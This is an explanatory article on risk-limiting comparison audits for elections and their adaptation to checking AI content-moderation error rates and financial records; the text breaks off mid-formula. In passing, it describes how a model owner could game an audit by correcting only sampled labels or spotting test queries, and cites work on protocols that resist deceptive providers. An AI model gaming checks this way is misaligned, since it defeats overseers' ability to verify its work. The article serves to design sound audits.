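# Comparison Audits as a Way to Verify AI Labelling and Content Moderation

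## What a comparison audit is and what it would check in an AI system

In a comparison audit, people re-examine a random sample of the items an automated system has processed and compare their answer on each item with the one the system recorded. Statisticians developed the design for elections, where the system is a ballot scanner and the items are paper ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes it for officials who have no statistician on staff. An auditor can use the number of disagreements in the sample to calculate how wrong the system's answers could be across the whole set. The calculation does not depend on how the system works, so the design may also suit AI systems that label and remove content.

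Suppose a social media company uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to label a million posts in one week as violating or not violating its rule against scams. The company removes the 28,000 posts labelled violating, leaves up the other 972,000, and announces that the classifier has an error rate of 2%. An outsider has little reason to believe the figure, because the company may have picked the test posts, hired the people who supplied the right answers, and run several tests before publishing the best result. Access to the model would not help much, since nobody can determine an error rate by inspecting the inside of a neural network. The outsider could check the figure far better by reviewing afresh a set of posts that the company could not pick and comparing the results with labels that it could not change.

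*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) says that a hand check of machine counts needs "something to check", "something to check against" and "an independent way to check". For the posts, the thing to check is the label the classifier recorded for each one. The thing to check against is the post itself, as the classifier read it. The company has to keep copies, because users edit and delete posts and platforms purge what they remove. The independent way to check is to have a person work out the label from the post and the rule alone.

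### The steps, and what goes wrong without them

In a comparison audit, the company first freezes its records. The auditor then draws a sample of posts, people label them, and the auditor counts the discrepancies between their labels and the company's records. Finally, the auditor uses the count to calculate a bound or make a decision.

To commit to its records, the company hands over or publishes a list of all million posts and their labels. If the list is confidential, it can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed a single label. Lindeman and Stark describe a 2011 audit of two city contests in Merced County, California. Before the audit, the organisers posted the software's reading of every ballot online so that anyone could verify that the readings did not change. Without such a commitment, the company could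 correct only the sampled labels and still pass the audit. The same danger arises when an auditor sends test items to a live model. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a protocol that makes the owner answer a large set of queries without learning which ones the auditor will use.

The list also has to match the claim. Election auditors begin by adding up the machine's subtotals, and they cannot proceed if the sum differs from the announced result. Here the auditor would check that the file holds a million labels and that 28,000 of them are "violating". A file can pass this check and still be incomplete. Hall and colleagues mention a voting system in Humboldt County, California, whose database silently dropped 197 ballots. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods*, a short guide from an American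 election organisation, therefore requires that the list of ballots not rely on data from the voting system. A platform's equivalent would be a count from its upload logs, because posts that skipped the classifier, or crashed it, never appear in the classifier's own output. This count must be accurate, because even small errors in the stated batch sizes can void the guarantee of the audits that use the smallest samples, as *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) points out.

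Once the records are fixed, the auditor draws a probability sample, in which every post has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Lindeman and Stark recommend rolling dice to produce a "seed", a starting number that a published algorithm turns into a long list of random-looking numbers. Nobody can predict the selection before the dice are rolled, and anyone with the seed can rerun the algorithm to confirm it. In Merced, the four people present each supplied two digits of the seed. If the auditor instead uses a convenient set, such as the posts whose authors appealed, they cannot validly generalize from it to the rest of the million posts.

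If the owner can predict the selection, it can clean up what the auditor will see. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025) describes a case from Meta's internal documents. Japanese regulators were judging the amount of scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram by searching Meta's public Ad Library. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days of the effort. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company was removing the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He may well be right about every ad that Meta deleted, but the regulators were using their searches as a rough sample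 of all the ads, and the clean-up made that sample unrepresentative.

Reviewers then label the sampled posts without seeing the machine's answer. A company is most likely to skip this step, because showing a reviewer the machine's label and asking whether it is right seems natural and quick. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a machine's labels affects the labels people choose. They hired 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, on conversations about vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, five people read each of 200 excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority tags matched 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had produced. When other workers saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, the match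 rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

GPT-4's tags were the same in every condition, but its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall (both defined below) into one number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.47 when measured against the unassisted tags to 0.79 against the assisted ones. The theme "basing decisions on data" was tagged in 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. Carelessness does not seem to explain the difference, because the workers with suggestions took no less time and failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the others. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts might resist the suggestions better than crowdworkers did, and that they chose a task on which people disagree anyway. But many moderation rules are just as open to interpretation, so an auditor who shows reviewers the label risks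 getting a low discrepancy count that has nothing to do with the classifier's accuracy.

To hide the AI system's labels from reviewers, the auditor has to mix removed posts with posts that were left up, as well as blank the label field. Reviewers who know that every post in the queue was removed also know how the system labelled each one. The auditor can reveal the labels after reviewers have recorded their own judgments, which can help catch examples they missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of annotation in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after recording a first judgment, and an expert later settled the disagreements. In several instances, the model had caught an example that the annotators had missed.

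The next step is to count the discrepancies. Lindeman and Stark insist that officials establish the rules for interpreting ballots before the audit starts. An AI audit needs rules set in advance for the same reason. If the scam policy is vague about, say, exaggerated investment advice, a company that sees the discrepancies first can argue for whichever reading eliminates the most. The rules also need to cover missing posts. Counting a post that the company cannot produce as a discrepancy is the cautious choice, since any other rule would reward the company for losing posts that count against it.

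The last step is to use the count to bound the discrepancy rate, or to make a decision based on a threshold that everyone agreed in advance. Hall and colleagues criticise a 2008 audit in Boulder County, Colorado, that had a good chance of finding at least one error if an outcome was wrong, but had no rule for what to do on finding one. It found errors in some contests. People and scanners sometimes read a hand-marked ballot differently, as people and classifiers sometimes label a post differently, so a single discrepancy is not enough to decide whether the outcome or the platform's claim is wrong. Election auditors can keep sampling under a stopping rule that leads to a full hand count if the evidence stays weak. A platform can rarely have people read all million posts, so it has to specify some other consequence, such as a larger sample or the withdrawal of the claim. In both settings, the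 risk limit is the largest chance that the procedure will confirm a false claim.

### What an error rate of 2% can hide

The claim of 2% needs unpacking before anyone tests it. Suppose that somebody knew the truth about every post, and that it came out like this:

| | Truly violating | Truly non-violating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled violating (removed) | 14,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| Labelled non-violating (left up) | 6,000 | 966,000 | 972,000 |
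| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 14,000 harmless posts the company removed are false positives, and the 6,000 scams it left up are false negatives. Together they are 20,000 errors in a million, so the error rate is 2% and the company's claim is true.

Prevalence, the share of all posts that violate the rule, is 20,000 out of 1,000,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of posts labelled violating that do violate the rule, is 14,000 out of 28,000, or 50%, so half of the removals were mistakes. Recall, the share of violating posts that the classifier caught, is 14,000 out of 20,000, or 70%. The false positive rate, the share of non-violating posts that the classifier labelled violating, is 14,000 out of 980,000, or about 1.4%.

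Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of removals that were wrong. Both count the same 14,000 wrongly removed posts, but the first divides them by all the harmless posts, which gives 1.4%, and the second divides them by all the removals, which gives 50%. A company could publish either as the rate at which it wrongly removes posts. The overall error rate is hardly more informative when violations are rare. A program that labelled every post in this batch non-violating would miss all 20,000 scams and still have the same 2% error rate as the classifier. An auditor therefore has to know which of these rates the owner is claiming before deciding where to draw the sample.

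### From discrepancies to a bound

Suppose the auditor draws 300 posts at random from the whole million and the reviewers agree with the machine on every one. The discrepancy rate in the million could still be above zero, because the draw may have been lucky. If that rate is *p*, each draw has a chance of 1 − *p* of showing agreement, and 300 agreements in a row have a chance of (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 0.5% that chance is 22%, so a clean sample would be no surprise. At 2% it is about 0.2%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance has fallen to exactly 5%:

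(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

A shortcut gives nearly the same figure. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/300. This is an example of the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on an event's rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations with no complications. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

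When the sample does contain discrepancies, the same reasoning needs a sum. With three discrepancies in 300, the auditor looks for the rate at which a result that good or better, meaning three discrepancies or fewer, would have a 5% chance. The binomial formula supplies the chance of exactly *k* discrepancies, and the auditor adds it up for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3:

Σ C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*) = 0.05,

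where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 300 posts are the discrepancies. A computer solves this at *p* = 0.0256, or about 2.6%. One discrepancy would have given 1.6%, and two would have given 2.1%. These are one-sided bounds. Many statistical programs print a two-sided 95% interval by default, and its upper end for three discrepancies is higher, at about 2.9%.

The 95% describes the audit procedure because, as Hall and colleagues remark of election outcomes, the reported result is either right or wrong, and only the sampling involves probability. If the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and confirms the company's claim whenever the one-sided bound falls below 2%, a classifier whose true discrepancy rate is 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, which is a risk limit of 5%. An auditor who kept adding posts and recalculating until the bound fell below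 2% would run a higher risk of confirming a false claim, and would need a formula designed for repeated checks.

Three discrepancies in 300 posts is an observed rate of 1%, half of what the company claimed, but the claim still fails because a sample of 300 can confirm it only with zero or one discrepancy. A classifier with a true discrepancy rate of 1% would pass such an audit only about one time in five. With 1,500 posts, the auditor can accept up to 20 discrepancies, and the same classifier would pass about nine times in ten. The formula does not include the size of the batch, so a sample of 300 posts gives the same bound for a hundred million posts as for one million.

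Precision and recall are harder to estimate. A random sample of 300 posts from this batch would contain about eight removed posts, and even if the reviewers upheld all eight removals, the 95% bound on the share of wrong removals would be 31%. To test precision, the auditor has to draw a separate sample from the 28,000 removals. Recall depends on how many violations remain among the 972,000 posts left up. If the auditor drew 300 of those and the reviewers found no scams, the bound of roughly 1% would still allow about 9,700 missed scams. With 14,000 correct removals, recall could then be as low as 59%.

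### What the bound takes for granted

So far, this section has treated every discrepancy as a machine error, which is correct only if the reviewers' answers, used as the reference labels, are right. Lindeman and Stark explicitly make a similar assumption for elections, that each ballot has a correct interpretation. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people miscount, but note that the law generally treats the hand count as the true outcome. A moderator's reading of a sarcastic post has no comparable legal status. If reviewers mislabel 2% of posts, a perfect classifier will show a discrepancy rate of 2%. A bad classifier may show almost no discrepancies if reviewers make the same mistakes it does.

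The bound also applies only to that week's million posts and the labels the classifier gave them. If the company later retrains the model, or the scammers change their wording, the bound still holds for the old posts, but a new sample is needed to guarantee anything about new ones.

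## Machine vote records checked against paper ballots

Election auditors usually need to know whether the reported winner really won, not the scanner's error rate. UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of teaching notes, observes that machines almost never count every vote perfectly, and that what matters is whether the errors were large enough to make a loser look like a winner. Because this question is narrow, a comparison audit can often finish after checking a few hundred ballots, even when millions of people voted.

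Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, developed the first risk-limiting audits in 2008. Hall and colleagues describe the first four uses in live elections, in three California counties that year. If the reported winner did not win, a risk-limiting audit has a large chance, fixed in advance, of leading to a full hand count, which then replaces the reported result. The audit never overturns a result based on a sample alone. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Lindeman and Stark warn that this is not the same as the chance that an audited result is wrong.

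The 2008 audits compared machine subtotals with hand counts for whole batches of ballots, such as all those from one precinct. Comparing single ballots takes far less work. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* gives figures of more than 500,000 hand readings for batches and around 1,200 for single ballots. Stark (2010) developed the single-ballot method in *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*, and two years later Lindeman and Stark turned it into a rule that officials can apply with pencil and paper.

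### Records, manifests and margins

A cast vote record lists the votes that a scanner read on one ballot. To find the matching paper ballot, auditors use a ballot manifest, which lists the batches in storage and the number of ballots in each. In Lindeman and Stark's example, a manifest lists three batches of 230, 312 and 280 ballots. The auditors number the ballots from 1 to 822, and if they draw 254 at random, they fetch the 24th ballot in the second batch.

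Producing the records can take longer than checking them. When voters feed their own ballots into a scanner, it usually shuffles them to protect secrecy, so nobody can tell which record belongs to which ballot. Merced's voting system could not report individual ballots, so the county made images of all 7,120 and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to read them. The auditors compared 198 ballots with his records and found no discrepancies. This confirmed the winners in his count, who were also the official winners. *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2024) cites a pilot in Rhode Island where setup took roughly six times as long as the audit, and one in Connecticut where producing the records accounted for 99% of the time spent. An AI classifier can log a label for each item as it works, which makes the records easier to produce.

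The number of ballots auditors need to check depends mainly on the diluted margin, which is the winner's reported lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. If 10,000 people vote and the scanners record 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, the diluted margin is 500/10,000, or 5%. The lead is divided by all ballots rather than by valid votes because a scanner may have recorded a vote on a blank ballot or missed one on a marked ballot.

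Auditors score each discrepancy by how correcting it would change the winner's lead. If the scanner recorded a vote for the winner but the paper shows a vote for the loser, the correction would take one vote from the winner and give one to the loser, so the error is a two-vote overstatement. If the paper shows marks for both candidates, the vote is invalid and the correction would only take one vote from the winner, so the error is a one-vote overstatement. Errors in the other direction are understatements, because correcting them would widen the lead. Lindeman and Stark expect occasional one-vote errors, since some voters mark ballots faintly or rest their pens on them. Two-vote overstatements should be rare, because a working scanner should not give one candidate's vote to another.

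### A bet on the reported winner

Suppose a million people vote, and the scanners report 510,000 votes for Alice and 490,000 for Bob. Alice's lead is 20,000 votes, a diluted margin of 2%. If she did not win, the records must overstate her lead by at least 20,000 votes after subtracting any understatements. That is an average of at least 0.02 votes per ballot. One record can overstate the lead by at most two votes, so at least 10,000 records, or 1% of them, would have to be wrong.

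The auditors look for evidence against that possibility with a calculation called the Kaplan-Markov test, which is easiest to follow as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of $1 and backs the reported result on every ballot drawn. Each draw multiplies the stake by

(1 − *d*/2γ) / (1 − μ/2γ).

Here *d* is the number of votes by which the record overstated the lead. It is 0 for a match, 1 or 2 for an overstatement, and −1 or −2 for an understatement. μ is the diluted margin, and γ is an "inflator", a number slightly above 1.

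If Alice did not win, *d* averages at least μ across all the ballots. The top of the fraction then averages no more than the bottom, so the bettor cannot expect the stake to grow, whichever records are wrong. A bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20. The stake can never fall below zero, so if the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching $20 would take home more than $1 on average, which is impossible if the stake cannot be expected to grow. The general result is called Ville's inequality. Auditors with a risk limit of 5% can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 1/0.05, or $20.

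The word "ever" means that auditors can check the stake after each ballot and stop whenever they like, which an ordinary 95% bound does not allow. However, they must take the ballots in random order. Lindeman and Stark note that officials may sort a sample by precinct to make the paper easier to fetch. Officials who do this must check the whole round before deciding whether to stop, or the precincts at the front of the pile will count for too much.

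The inflator protects the audit from a single bad ballot. If γ were exactly 1, a two-vote overstatement would multiply the stake by zero, and no number of later matches could restore it. A county could end up counting every ballot by hand because somebody had pulled the wrong sheet from a box. Setting γ at 1.039, close to the value Lindeman and Stark use, leaves the bettor with just under 4% of the stake. With a diluted margin of 2% and a risk limit of 5%, the possible draws have these effects:

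| Result of the draw | Stake multiplied by | Ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1.0097 | 310 if every ballot matches |
| One-vote overstatement | 0.52 | about 68 more |
| Two-vote overstatement | 0.038 | about 340 more |
| One-vote understatement | 1.50 | about 41 fewer |
| Two-vote understatement | 1.98 | about 70 fewer |

Each match raises the stake by just under 1%, so the stake passes $20 on the 310th match. (A common approximation, 2γ × ln 20 / μ, gives 311.) A single one-vote overstatement cuts the stake nearly in half, and the auditors need about 68 more matches to make up for it, for a total of 378 ballots. With γ at 1, a sample with no discrepancies could stop at 299 ballots, so the inflator adds 11 ballots here.

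Lindeman and Stark's pencil version has a risk limit of 10%. If auditors find no discrepancies, they can stop once the number of ballots reaches 4.8 divided by the diluted margin, which is 240 ballots for a 2% margin. A single one-vote overstatement raises that to 310. The pencil version closely matches the full formula for overstatements and one-vote understatements, but it lets a two-vote understatement offset 88% of a two-vote overstatement, while the full formula lets it offset only about a fifth. Auditors who find a two-vote understatement should therefore use the full formula.

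Officials planning an audit have to allow for a few discrepancies, because going back to the warehouse for a second round is expensive. For a 2% margin and a 5% risk limit, Fuller, Harrison and Russell list 548 ballots, which is enough to allow for three one-vote overstatements and 238 more than a sample with no discrepancies needs.

### Counting without the machine's records

Where no records of individual ballots exist, auditors can use ballot polling. They draw ballots at random, read the votes, and stop when the sample favours the reported winner strongly enough. The only machine result they need is the winner.

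*A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) explains that the evidence builds up in much the same way in ballot polling. In the simplest form of BRAVO, the most widely tried method, a vote for Alice multiplies the stake by twice her reported share of 51%, or 1.02, and a vote for Bob multiplies it by 0.98. If the two candidates really tied, the gains and losses cancel on average. If Alice really has 51% of the vote, the stake rises on about 51 of every 100 ballots and falls on the rest, so it typically grows by only about 0.02% per ballot.

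At that rate, turning $1 into $20 takes about 15,000 ballots on average, roughly 48 times as many as the comparison audit needs when every record matches. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) similarly says that polling typically requires more than 10,000 ballots at this margin.

Polling takes so many ballots in a close contest because auditors are, in effect, trying to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one. In a comparison audit of an accurate machine, nearly every draw is a match, so the few mismatches stand out. Halving the margin roughly doubles the sample for a comparison audit and quadruples it for polling. Polling is adequate in a landslide. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots, out of 13.7 million, could have confirmed at a 10% risk limit that Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61% of the vote.

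### Elections as averages

Alice and Bob's contest is the simplest kind. Some elections fill several seats, require a two-thirds majority, or let voters rank the candidates. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) shows how to audit many of these by testing only statements of the form "the average of this list of numbers is greater than 1/2". The framework is called SHANGRLA, after the initials of the paper's title.

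In a contest between Alice and Bob, the list contains 1 for each vote for Alice, 0 for each vote for Bob, and 1/2 for each invalid ballot. The average exceeds 1/2 exactly when Alice has more votes than Bob. SHANGRLA calls the claim that the average exceeds 1/2 an "assertion", and the rule that turns a ballot into a number an "assorter". A more complicated election needs several assertions, and the reported result is right if all of them are true.

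A comparison audit applies the assorter *A* both to the paper and to the machine record, and combines the two results into a new number for each ballot. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More With Less*, set out the formula for this "overstatement assorter". For a contest like Alice's it is

*B* = (1 + *A*(paper) − *A*(record)) / (2 − ν),

where ν is twice the reported average minus 1. Alice's reported average is 0.51, so ν is 0.02. A match gives 1/1.98, or about 0.505. A one-vote overstatement gives half of that, and a two-vote overstatement gives 0. The average of *B* across all the ballots is above 1/2 exactly when Alice won. A bettor who multiplies the stake by 2*B* at each draw is carrying out the Kaplan-Markov test with γ set to 1.

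Putting everything in terms of averages lets statisticians improve the betting without reworking the theory for each type of election. Stark (2022) introduced ALPHA, a test in which the bettor adjusts each bet based on the ballots already drawn. The bettor chooses each bet before seeing the next ballot, so the bettor can still expect no profit if the reported result is wrong. ALPHA also works when auditors set each ballot aside after reading it, or draw separate samples from different groups of ballots. BRAVO allows neither, although some laws require separate samples.

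### Missing records and unweighted mismatches

Many voting systems can link a record to each postal ballot but not to each ballot cast in person. Stark (2023), in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, showed that auditors can make up the missing records, as long as they add up to the reported totals. This works because the total overstatement of a candidate's lead is the reported lead minus the true lead, and neither number depends on how the reported votes are spread across the ballots.

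The ONEAudit method spreads each precinct's reported votes evenly across its ballots. If a precinct reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, she led by 800 votes on 1,000 ballots, so each ballot gets a record showing a lead of 0.8 votes for Alice. If the auditors then draw a ballot for Alice, its record understated her lead by 0.2 votes, and if they draw one for Bob, its record overstated her lead by 1.8 votes.

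In Stark's example, 20,000 people voted and the diluted margin is 5%. With a real record for every ballot, the audit could stop after about 125 ballots at a 5% risk limit, while polling would take about 2,300. If half the ballots have real records and the rest come from precincts that split 900 to 100, ONEAudit needs about 800 ballots. If those precincts split 990 to 10, it needs only about 170, because the made-up records are then close to the truth for nearly every voter.

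For some elections, such as those using the single transferable vote (which fills several seats from ranked ballots), nobody has found an efficient way to work out how each possible error would affect the result. Ek and colleagues propose counting the errors instead. Their mismatch-based audit needs a lower bound on the number of records that would have to be wrong for the reported result to be wrong. In Alice's contest that number is 10,000, or 1% of the records. The audit tests whether the share of records that differ from the paper is below this threshold, *v*. Each record scores 0 if it differs from the paper and 1/(2 − 2*v*) if it matches, so the average score exceeds 1/2 exactly when the mismatch rate is below *v*.

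The drawback of this simplicity is that a vote for Bob recorded for Alice counts the same as a vote for Alice recorded for Bob, although finding the second kind of error makes Alice's win more certain. In simulations, Ek and colleagues found that the workload was about the same as in an ordinary comparison audit in some scenarios and much larger in others. They recommend the method mainly for elections that use systems like the single transferable vote, where no better method exists. It is the most useful design for auditing an AI system, because it tests a claim about a discrepancy rate.

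### What Colorado's audits find

In 2017 Colorado became the first American state to complete a statewide risk-limiting audit, and it has run one in every statewide election since. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the risk limit for comparison audits at 5% in statewide contests and 10% in countywide ones. Counties must upload a ballot manifest, a file of cast vote records and a cryptographic hash, even when they are practising before an election. Colorado Public Radio (2022) reported that the state was using a risk limit of about 3%, and that no audit had yet led to a full recount.

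The audits turn up discrepancies, including hundreds after the 2020 presidential election. According to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*, the most common reason is that the audit board fetched a different ballot from the one the software had selected. Another common reason is that the board entered the voter's choices incorrectly. Both are auditors' mistakes, and Colorado Public Radio also attributes most of the discrepancies to human error during the audit.

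State employees examine every discrepancy to determine its probable cause, and the Colorado Secretary of State's office has published the results since the 2020 primary. Its *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report*, for example, identifies the county, contest and individual ballot for each discrepancy and includes notes from the office's voting systems team. Anyone who doubts the official account can therefore start from the list of ballots instead of a summary.

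In November 2024 the Colorado Secretary of State said that no audit since 2017 had traced a discrepancy to the voting system "not working as intended". That does not rule out scanner errors, because a scanner working as intended can still read a faint mark as a blank. The office also oversees these elections, so it has an interest in how discrepancies are explained. Still, the people who retrieve the ballots and type in the votes plausibly make more mistakes than the scanners do.

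The Kaplan-Markov formula treats such mistakes the same way as scanner errors. If the board fetches the wrong ballot and finds a vote for Bob where the record shows one for Alice, the stake falls by 96%. Auditors' mistakes therefore mostly add work to the audit. But they can also hide an error if the wrong ballot happens to match the record, and the guarantee does not cover that. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that auditors read the votes correctly, which includes fetching the right ballots and applying the legal rules for interpreting marks.

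In an audit of content labels, fetching the right item is easy because each post has a database identifier, but applying the rules correctly is much harder than it is for ballots. Colorado's experience suggests that an auditor should investigate the cause of each discrepancy and publish the findings, and should not quietly drop discrepancies that someone later blames on the reviewers.

### Ambiguous marks and rival records

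Some discrepancies occur without anyone making a mistake. If a voter half-fills one oval and puts a small tick beside another, two careful people may read the ballot differently. A conventional record contains only one reading, and if the audit board chooses another, the disagreement looks like a machine error. Fuller, Pai and Russell cite estimates that discrepancy rates can be as high as 0.5%, and propose two ways of dealing with disputed readings.

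They first suggest letting the record show that a mark is ambiguous. In the simpler, "conservative" version, the record lists every reasonable reading of the ballot, and the board's reading counts as a discrepancy only if it is not on the list. In the "Bayesian" version, the record gives each reading a probability. One ballot in their example has a 72% chance of being a vote for the first candidate, a 26% chance of being no vote, and a 2% chance of being a vote for the second. The board still settles on a single reading, and the size of the discrepancy depends on how far that reading is from the predicted probabilities.

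At a 1% margin, the Bayesian records reduce the number of ballots sampled by more than 10%. The conservative version achieves most of the improvement and is easier to explain to the public. Both also help auditors tell a disagreement over a smudge from a real failure. The alternative is to have people settle every unclear ballot before the audit. For Louisiana's roughly two million presidential votes, they would have to examine about 10,000 ballots, while the audit needs only about 1,000 at a 1% margin.

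A record that listed every possible reading of every ballot could never be wrong, but it would not show that anyone had won. Similarly, if a classifier could mark posts as "arguable" and the auditor accepted either label for them, the company could reduce its discrepancies by marking more posts as arguable. The company would therefore have to commit to its list of arguable posts before the sample was drawn, and publish the number of such posts next to its error rate.

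The other proposal, the contested audit, lets each candidate submit a complete set of records to support a claim to victory. The candidates' representatives examine the ballots under supervision, or point their own cameras at them during scanning. If Alice's records show that she won and Bob's show that he won, the two sets must contradict each other on at least one ballot. The auditor fetches that ballot and sees which set is wrong. An auditor who threw out a set of records after one error could settle a dispute among *k* sets by checking only *k* − 1 ballots.

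In practice the auditor has to allow for a few errors and lost ballots, which raises the number of ballots needed, but that number does not depend on the margin. A contest with a 0.1% lead takes no more ballots than one with a 10% lead. Each additional ballot also cuts the risk sharply, and Fuller and colleagues suggest that a small sample could reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. A state could run an ordinary risk-limiting audit first and hold the contested audit only if a losing candidate objected, who would then pay most of the cost.

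The method depends on at least one side submitting honest, accurate records and on there being a winner however people read the unclear marks. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that candidates with less money may struggle to produce a full set of records.

A similar method could work for content moderation. A campaign group could run its own classifier over the million posts and submit its labels alongside the platform's, and the auditor would examine a random sample of the posts on which the two disagreed. This would efficiently show whose labels were better on the disputed posts. It would not give the platform's error rate, because both classifiers may have missed the same scams, and the auditor would never look at those. In an election, mistakes shared by both sets of records don't undermine the method, because they cannot explain why one set has Alice winning and the other has Bob.

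### From a winner to an error rate

The mismatch-based audit needs almost no changes to test the scam classifier's claimed error rate of 2% instead of Alice's victory, assuming for now that the reviewers are always right. The auditor sets the threshold *v* at 2% and tests whether the discrepancy rate is lower. A bettor who suspects that the true rate is 1% could multiply the stake by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, for each match and by 0.01/0.02, or one half, for each discrepancy. If the true rate is 2% or more, the stake will not grow on average. The auditor can check the stake after every post and confirm the claim when the stake reaches $20, with a risk limit of 5%.

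A clean sample would confirm the claim after 296 posts, about as quickly as a clean sample of ballots confirms Alice's 2% lead, but a clean sample of posts is much less likely. If the classifier's true error rate is 1%, the audit will take about 960 posts on average. If the rate is 1.8%, even a bettor who guesses that figure correctly will need about 28,000. The company's claim is true in both cases, but it becomes harder to confirm as the error rate approaches the limit.

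Election auditors seldom face this problem, because a reported lead usually leaves a lot of room for error. For Alice to have lost, at least 1% of the records in her contest would have to be wrong, even if every error were two votes in her favour. If the scanners made one-vote errors on 0.1% of ballots instead of 0.05%, she would still have won, and the auditors would at most need to check some more ballots. The company, however, is making a claim about the very errors that an election margin would absorb, and a classifier whose error rate rises from 1% to 2% has used up its entire allowance.

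Errors in an election can also cancel out. If the scanners give Alice 500 of Bob's votes and give Bob 500 of Alice's, her lead is unchanged. The scam classifier's wrongful removals and missed scams do not cancel, because both count towards its error rate. They would have partly cancelled, as in an election, if the company had said only how many posts violated the rule. The 6,000 missed scams would have offset 6,000 of the wrongful removals, leaving the count 8,000 too high.

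The large saving over ballot polling has no equivalent for error rates either. Auditors can poll ballots because the paper alone shows who won, and machine records then make the job easier. Posts don't show how the classifier labelled them, so an auditor can't measure its error rate without the machine records. Made-up records that match the totals, as in ONEAudit, would not help, because Ek and colleagues point out that they may differ from the real ballots in a great many places, with the errors cancelling out. If a company kept only its weekly totals, an auditor could not check its classifier's error rate.

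Reviewers' own mistakes also matter more here than in an election audit. When Colorado's audit boards fetch the wrong ballot, the audit can usually still confirm the winner if the lead is comfortable, but each post that reviewers mislabel can use up part of the company's 2% allowance.

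## Financial audits directed by AI predictions

Election auditors usually give every ballot the same chance of selection, because every ballot carries the same weight. Invoices can differ in value by a factor of a thousand, so accountants check the large ones more often. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this practice with the betting test from election audits. It also shows how an auditor can use an AI model's predictions about which records are wrong without having to trust them. The audit it describes measures how much is wrong, so it resembles a check on a classifier's error rate more closely than an election audit does.

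### Sampling money instead of invoices

The accounting practice is called monetary-unit sampling. For a company with €1 million of recorded sales, the auditor treats the invoices as a continuous line of a million euros. The auditor picks a random starting point, takes every 20,000th euro from there, and checks the invoice each of those euros belongs to. A €500 invoice has a 2.5% chance of selection, a €10,000 invoice has a 50% chance, and any invoice of €20,000 or more is certain to be selected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out sampling methods for audits of EU regional and other funds, describes this kind of selection and requires auditors to check every item above the sampling interval (€20,000 in this example).

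The method is at least fifty years old. The National Academies Press' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* lists a 1973 article by Anderson and Teitlebaum that explained it to a wider audience as "dollar-unit sampling". The bibliography also describes a 1981 study of 81 audits of inventories and customer debts, which suggested that larger accounts may have higher error rates. That would be a second reason to check larger accounts more often.

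If an invoice recorded at €500 should have been €300, 40% of its recorded value is wrong, so the auditor counts the sampled euro as 40% wrong. The average over all the sampled euros estimates the misstated share of the money. The method works best for values that are too high. An invoice recorded at €50 that should have been €5,000 is unlikely to be sampled, and one recorded at zero never will be. The EU regulation puts items with zero or negative values in a separate population, for which auditors do not calculate an error rate.

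### What the audit has to estimate

Shekhar and colleagues start with a file of *N* transactions. Transaction *i* has a recorded value *M*(*i*) and a true value *M*\*(*i*), which the auditor learns only by checking it. Its misstated fraction is

*f*(*i*) = |*M*\*(*i*) − *M*(*i*)| / *M*(*i*),

which they assume lies between 0 and 1. If π(*i*) is the transaction's share of all the recorded money, the misstated share of the whole file is

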